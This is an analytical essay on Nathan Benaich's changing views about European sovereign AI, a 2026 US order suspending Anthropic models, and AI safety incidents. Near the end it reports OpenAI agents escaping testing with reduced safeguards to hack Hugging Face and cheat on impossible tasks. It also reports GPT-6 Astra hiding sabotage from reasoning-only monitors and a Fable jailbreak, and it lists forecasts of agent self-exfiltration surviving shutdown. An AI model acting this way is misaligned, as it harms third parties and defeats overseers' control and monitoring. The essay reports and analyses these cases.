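When TBPN's hosts doubted that many people would pay $200 a month for AI, Benaich cited a survey from his report. He said 95% of respondents used AI in both their personal and professional lives, about 75% paid for it themselves, and 10% spent $200 a month or more.

The transcript gives the number of people he surveyed as "about 200". The correct number is 1,183, according to Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*, and the launch essay rounds it to 1,200. Either he misspoke or the transcription software dropped the first part of "1,200". According to the essay, 95% used AI "at work or home", a weaker claim than the one he made on air.

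Dubach first called the survey relatively small, then added an update accepting that 1,200 people would be enough even for a national poll. He still objected that the respondents had chosen to take part. Someone who volunteers for a survey about AI probably uses it already, and a larger sample of volunteers would have the same bias. More than 90% of the respondents were also highly educated.

Another critic, commenting on Air Street Press (2025) while the survey was being prepared, said the survey's wording broke the basic rules of questionnaire design and that nobody should draw conclusions from it. According to the reply, the survey was meant as an informal snapshot of the community. Benaich likewise says on the report's website that it gives no adoption rate for the wider population. Outlook Business still applied the result to "working professionals" in three regions.

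The TBPN hosts wanted to know whether the market for expensive subscriptions was running out of customers. That can't be answered from a survey of enthusiasts, which shows that some of them pay a lot, as the hosts already assumed. Benaich said on the show that his respondents were an educated crowd and that the numbers surprised him.

### Europe and sovereign AI

Benaich argued in 2023 that Europe should build infrastructure and avoid broad AI laws. By October 2025 the EU was offering about $1.1 billion to increase the use of AI in important industries. When TBPN's hosts asked him about the plan, he compared it to the scene in the film *Zoolander* in which the hero sees an architect's model and complains that the building is only big enough for ants.

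Science|Business noted that the plan was for using AI, and that the EU had separately pledged €20 billion for "gigafactories", its name for very large computing centres. The EU was still far behind the US. The report counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the US that year and $8 billion in the EU, and put US computing capacity at 17 times the EU's.

One of the hosts said that Europe had never built its own Google and had been fine. Benaich replied with two examples of governments trying to avoid American technology. Quaero, a government-funded search engine meant to represent European interests, "flopped". France refused for years to buy software from Palantir, the American data-analysis company, then "caved in". He thought France had by then wasted about as much as the software would have cost, though he gave no figures.

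Benaich said every country now wanted to be sovereign in AI, an idea he called "a meme or a misnomer". A country that buys Nvidia chips and American or Chinese software, he argued, has only installed someone else's technology on its own soil. The technology needs updates, and "they can be switched off, basically." One of the hosts added that the chips soon wear out, and Benaich agreed. To him, sovereignty would mean "we control our fate", and buying a data centre doesn't achieve that, though it is "great for the suppliers", who have gained another market.

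The switch-off argument is strongest for AI that runs on the seller's own computers, because the seller can end access at once, as a US order showed in June 2026. It is weaker for chips, because a seller can refuse to send spare parts or newer chips, but those already installed will normally keep working for a while. It hardly applies to open-weight models, since nobody can take back a file that a government has downloaded. A country running Qwen on its own machines would depend on Alibaba for the next version but not for the current one. Benaich had just published a report on how good open-weight models had become, but he didn't mention them here.

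The argument also doesn't count against money that a country spends on its own researchers, chips or models, because no foreign seller could switch those off. His only example against that kind of spending was Quaero, a failed search engine, which shows that governments can waste money on copying an American product, but not that they always will. The Palantir story is a warning against refusing to buy a foreign product before there is anything to replace it.

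Benaich was more careful in his report than on air. The report warned of "sovereignty washing" and said that sovereign AI projects could make a country more dependent on foreign suppliers if they came "without support for indigenous capabilities". On this view, the mistake is buying foreign systems without also supporting domestic capabilities. This view also fits better with his complaint about the EU's plan, since he would have little reason to mock a small budget if a large one were pointless too.

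Benaich's definition of sovereignty is too strict. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country can claim to be fully self-sufficient in AI. If so, no country controls its fate in Benaich's sense, and it is more practical to ask how much a country could keep running if a supplier cut it off. Even a modest domestic industry might help it keep more running.

His argument about the suppliers was better supported. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been travelling the world to urge governments to buy chips in the name of independence, and Nvidia later reported more than $30 billion of sovereign AI revenue for its 2026 financial year. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar point, that sovereignty is becoming something companies sell. The revenue doesn't prove that suppliers gain more than their customers, who may get useful computing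 power for the money. But Benaich has invested in suppliers of computing power, so he had little to gain from telling governments that such purchases wouldn't make them independent.

A year later, Europe was still spending far less than the American companies. Benaich reported that four of those companies expected to make about $733 billion in capital investments in 2026, while the EU's first contribution to its gigafactories was €1 billion. He warned that the two figures measure different things, and noted that the European plan was seeking up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors.

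## March to December 2026: dependence on American AI and calls to slow down

In a March 2026 interview, Benaich still argued that Europe didn't need its own version of Google. The US government then cut foreigners off from two of the most capable models in the world, and by late June he was arguing that a country needed a credible AI model of its own to be sovereign. His later views come from an essay in June and the essay that launched his annual report on 8 October.

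### The March interview and the new fund

Benaich went on TBPN on 25 March, two days after announcing a $232 million fund, the largest any solo investor has raised in Europe. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he thought European governments had been misguided to spend hundreds of millions on search engines such as Quaero in the hope of capturing local culture better. He preferred founders who try to sell worldwide from their first day, such as those of ElevenLabs, which doesn't present itself as a European alternative.

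He made an exception for defence and security, where he thought geopolitics gave countries a real reason to want their own suppliers. His example was Greece, where he has invested in the defence company Delian. He said sceptics had dismissed the country as a holiday resort until drones hit British bases in Cyprus.

The exception for defence closely matches his investments. *Air Street Capital announces $232M Fund III to back AI-first companies* lists defence as one of the fund's four areas. Benaich plans to back only about 20 companies, with first cheques of up to $15 million, so each one matters a good deal to the fund's returns. He may still be right about defence. But a foreign government can also block a country's access to the software in its hospitals, and in March he didn't apply the argument that widely.

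### The June order

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying, but its older models kept working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

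The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that mainly involved asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious reason to play the problem down. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

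Access returned in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" while leaving Fable 5 restricted. According to MeriTalk, the department then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more with the government. Anthropic began restoring both models worldwide on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the talks as a way to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026), a condition that offered European customers little reassurance.

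Benaich had warned on TBPN the previous October that suppliers could switch off the systems countries were buying. He was right about models that run on the supplier's own computers. The order also showed that a supplier can be made to do this against its will, which he hadn't mentioned on the show. Anthropic objected but complied, so a good relationship with the company didn't protect European customers. Britain's AI Security Institute had even helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

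### Benaich's case for a European alternative

About a week after the order, Benaich published *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* in Air Street Press, an essay expanded from remarks he had made to leaders of frontier AI labs. He argued that the debate about AI risk had focused on how powerful the systems were becoming and neglected who controlled access to them. He wrote that Europeans were "renting intelligence" from American companies, and that a single directive could interrupt a hospital's scans, a bank's fraud checks and a defence ministry's planning at once.

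The June order caused nothing like the damage Benaich described. Anthropic had released Fable only four days earlier, too recently for many hospitals to depend on it, and an institution using one of the company's older models would have noticed no change. Europe lost the newest tools for 19 days. A broader order could cause that damage, though, and Washington might give as little notice as it did in June.

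Benaich did not think Europe could match American spending. "The goal is not parity, it is leverage," he wrote. He argued that a country needed a model good enough to rely on if it were cut off from American AI, so that it could negotiate for access knowing it had an alternative. He wanted governments to be demanding early customers for AI, companies to have their own models and computing power where it mattered most, and universities to take less from start-ups founded by their researchers.

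His precedent was the British financial regulator's "sandbox" of 2016, which let start-ups test products on real customers under supervision without waiting years for authorisation. He credits the regulator's pro-innovation culture with helping London become Europe's capital of financial technology. The sandbox is a weak model for AI because it gave start-ups permission, while Europe's AI companies, by Benaich's own account, mostly need money. A friendlier regulator would not close their spending gap with American technology giants. In the same essay, he put the giants' spending on AI infrastructure at about $450 billion a year and said that one xAI site in Memphis had more than half a million AI chips.

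In the October launch essay, Benaich restated the goal as "enough domestic capability to keep essential work running through a cutoff", plus something to bargain with. He now suggested this could be land with a power supply and data-centre capacity, if Europe could lower its energy prices and sort out planning permission.

This extends his October 2025 account of the danger but revises his remedy. He still thinks that a data centre on home soil gives a country no control over the foreign models inside it. But on TBPN in 2025, he took sovereignty to mean controlling one's own fate, which hardly any country could achieve. By 2026 he was judging it by whether a country could get through a cut-off, a much more useful standard because a government can plan for it and measure its progress. He had also moved well beyond his March view that sovereignty mattered mainly in defence.

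The bargaining chip is the least convincing part of the argument. American labs need electricity and sites, so a European country with both has something to offer them. But the labs didn't cut Europe off in June, and Anthropic already wanted its foreign customers back. European land and power would help in another dispute only if the US government cared enough about the labs' access to them to change its mind.

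### Replies from Europe

The order persuaded others in Europe that they needed their own AI. In October George Williamson, head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said the UK should not depend on foreign systems that could be cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). His position is close to Benaich's, though it is not clear how capable Williamson thinks a British model would need to be.

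The heads of two European AI companies want Europe to keep developing frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes the chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, as saying "We need our own models." Arthur Mensch of Mistral warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on the frontier. Both run companies that build models, so they would gain from the policy they recommend. But the June settlement gives Mensch's warning some support, since the Commerce Department let selected partners have Mythos 5 before everyone else.

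Benaich never told Europe to abandon frontier AI, and his disagreement with Mensch may be smaller than it looks. Much depends on how long a European model would stay good enough. If American models improve quickly, it could fall behind within a year or two and leave its owner with little to bargain with. Benaich's June essay suggests this could happen, because it argued that AI was starting to improve itself and that the gap would therefore compound. By October he was calling for sustained spending on researchers, computing power, energy and "successive model generations", which could cost close to what Mensch wants Europe to spend.

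The EU plans to build computing centres called gigafactories. By Benaich's test, these will make Europe less dependent only if Europeans use them to train and run models they control, rather than to run rented American models.

The EU's AI envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). But in October, by Benaich's account, Europe was still raising public and private money for the gigafactories.

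### AI that helps to build AI

Benaich argues for urgency because of how fast he thinks AI is improving. In the October essay, he wrote that models were approaching the maximum score within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. When all the leading models score near the maximum, a test no longer shows which is better, so he wanted new tests that measure what models can do reliably.

He also thought people could get much more out of existing models. In a coding study he cited, researchers gave an open-weight model called GLM-5.1 better tools, context and feedback without changing the model. Its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. He blamed a "human skill issue" for much of the gap between people who benefit from AI and people who don't. He invests in AI products and so has an interest in this conclusion, although the study does show that the setup around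 a model matters.

Benaich was most excited by research in which AI helps build better AI. According to an internal Anthropic index, the company's model Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work on Anthropic's models in August, up from under 1% in February. Human researchers still set the tasks and supervised the work. Benaich also pointed to Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent edits a model's training code, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if it helps. The agent repeats this overnight on a single chip.

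Neither example shows that AI can improve itself without people. The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude took over the easier quarter, the remaining human work could still limit the speed of the research. In October, Benaich wrote that sustained and fully autonomous self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated". He had been less careful in June, when he used self-improvement to argue that Europe was running out of time.

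He thinks the missing ability is scientific taste, meaning the ability to choose which experiments to run, spot a promising direction and know when to abandon a familiar one. Published papers are poor training material for this because they leave out most of the failures and rejected alternatives. His view seems at odds with the advice he gave founders on TBPN in March. He told them to avoid competing with the big labs by staying away from coding tools and AI for science, and to build products around taste and unwritten know-how, which he thought general models wouldn't replicate. If AI agents acquire taste in science, they may acquire it in other fields too, and those founders will have less protection than he suggested. He also hasn't followed his own advice about science, since he has invested in Profluent, which builds models for designing proteins.

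### Who can order a pause

The most serious incident in Benaich's October essay happened while OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, and its agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after OpenAI accidentally gave them impossible tasks, including some that had identified this way of cheating as unethical.

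When Hugging Face then tried to investigate, American companies' filters blocked its requests because the evidence contained attack commands, so it used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In June, Benaich had written that relying on Chinese models would give Europe a "thornier" dependency. That may be true of a whole country's infrastructure, but the Chinese model worked in this emergency when the American ones didn't.

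OpenAI paused some of its frontier reinforcement-learning work after the attack, and Anthropic described pauses and rollbacks in selected research. Dario Amodei and employees of frontier labs then called for slower progress and international coordination. Benaich neither endorsed the calls nor dismissed them. He wrote that the practical questions were who could require a pause, what would permit a restart and how anyone would verify compliance, and added, "It won't be easy." Rike and Buchanan (2026) were blunter, leading their newsletter, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, with "The Unenforceable AI Pacing Pledge".

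The June order answers some of Benaich's questions, though he doesn't make the connection. The Commerce Department could force a company to withdraw a model within hours, and it let the company restore access in return for better safeguards and closer cooperation. But the order restricted who could use two finished models, and it is harder to check that a lab has stopped developing the next one. Benaich notes that policy proposals now distinguish research into new capabilities from serving existing customers. A lab can use the same chips for both, so an inspector who sees a busy data centre learns little about which it is doing.

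His tone had changed a great deal since 2023, when he told Smith that being an "AI doomer" was partly a way to raise money. In 2026 he reported the labs' warnings without questioning their motives, although he had been suspicious of incumbents before and a slowdown could benefit whoever is already ahead. Some of the difference may be because people choose their words more carefully in essays than in interviews. He hadn't become a doomer, and in June he still described the real risk as dependence on foreign AI and "not rogue machines".

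By October, Benaich could cite actual incidents, whereas the dangers he discussed in 2023 had been mostly hypothetical. In one, a group in northern Yemen had used several copies of Claude as a software team to write guidance software for weapons. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The incident supported his earlier point that AI could be dangerous well short of AGI. He also cited OpenAI tests in which its GPT-6 Astra model became better at hiding sabotage from monitors that read only its reasoning. When the monitors could also see its actions, its sabotage almost never went undetected. He concluded that oversight had to track what agents do.

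### Last year's forecasts and the new ones

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records two hits, five partials and three misses for Benaich's 2025 forecasts, the lowest share of full hits for any edition. One of the misses was a forecast about sovereignty. He had expected "AI neutrality" to emerge as a foreign policy doctrine among countries that couldn't develop their own AI, but found no country that had adopted such a doctrine for that reason.

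Benaich counted two forecasts as hits, but "partial" would have been a fairer grade for one of them. He had predicted that a major AI lab would return to releasing frontier models openly to win over the Trump administration. As evidence, he cites open-weight releases by the start-up Poolside and the chip maker Nvidia, a promise by another start-up, Reflection, to do the same, and major labs' support for open-weight advocacy. None of this shows a major lab releasing a frontier model to please the White House.

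The forecast about scientific discovery, for which Benaich gave himself partial credit, is more informative about progress. He had predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful discovery, from hypothesis to finished paper. Three groups reported discoveries by their systems, but scientists didn't broadly agree that the results were significant. He was right to withhold full credit, because "meaningful" was the hard part of the forecast.

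For the year to October 2027 he made nine forecasts, none of them about Europe or sovereign AI. These five bear most directly on how capable AI becomes and whether people can control it:

- An agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model.
- An autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda beats human-led model research, given equal time and computing power.
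- Hackers use an attack led by AI to take all the weights of a top lab's closed frontier model.
- An agent copies itself outside its environment and keeps operating after someone shuts down the original.
- "AGI 2027."

The forecast about the AI research team is the best of these, because equal time and computing power would make the comparison fair and a win would show much more than a rising share of Anthropic's work would. The last forecast is the boldest, but also the worst, because the forecast page doesn't define AGI or give a test for it. Benaich will have to decide what he meant when he grades it in 2027.
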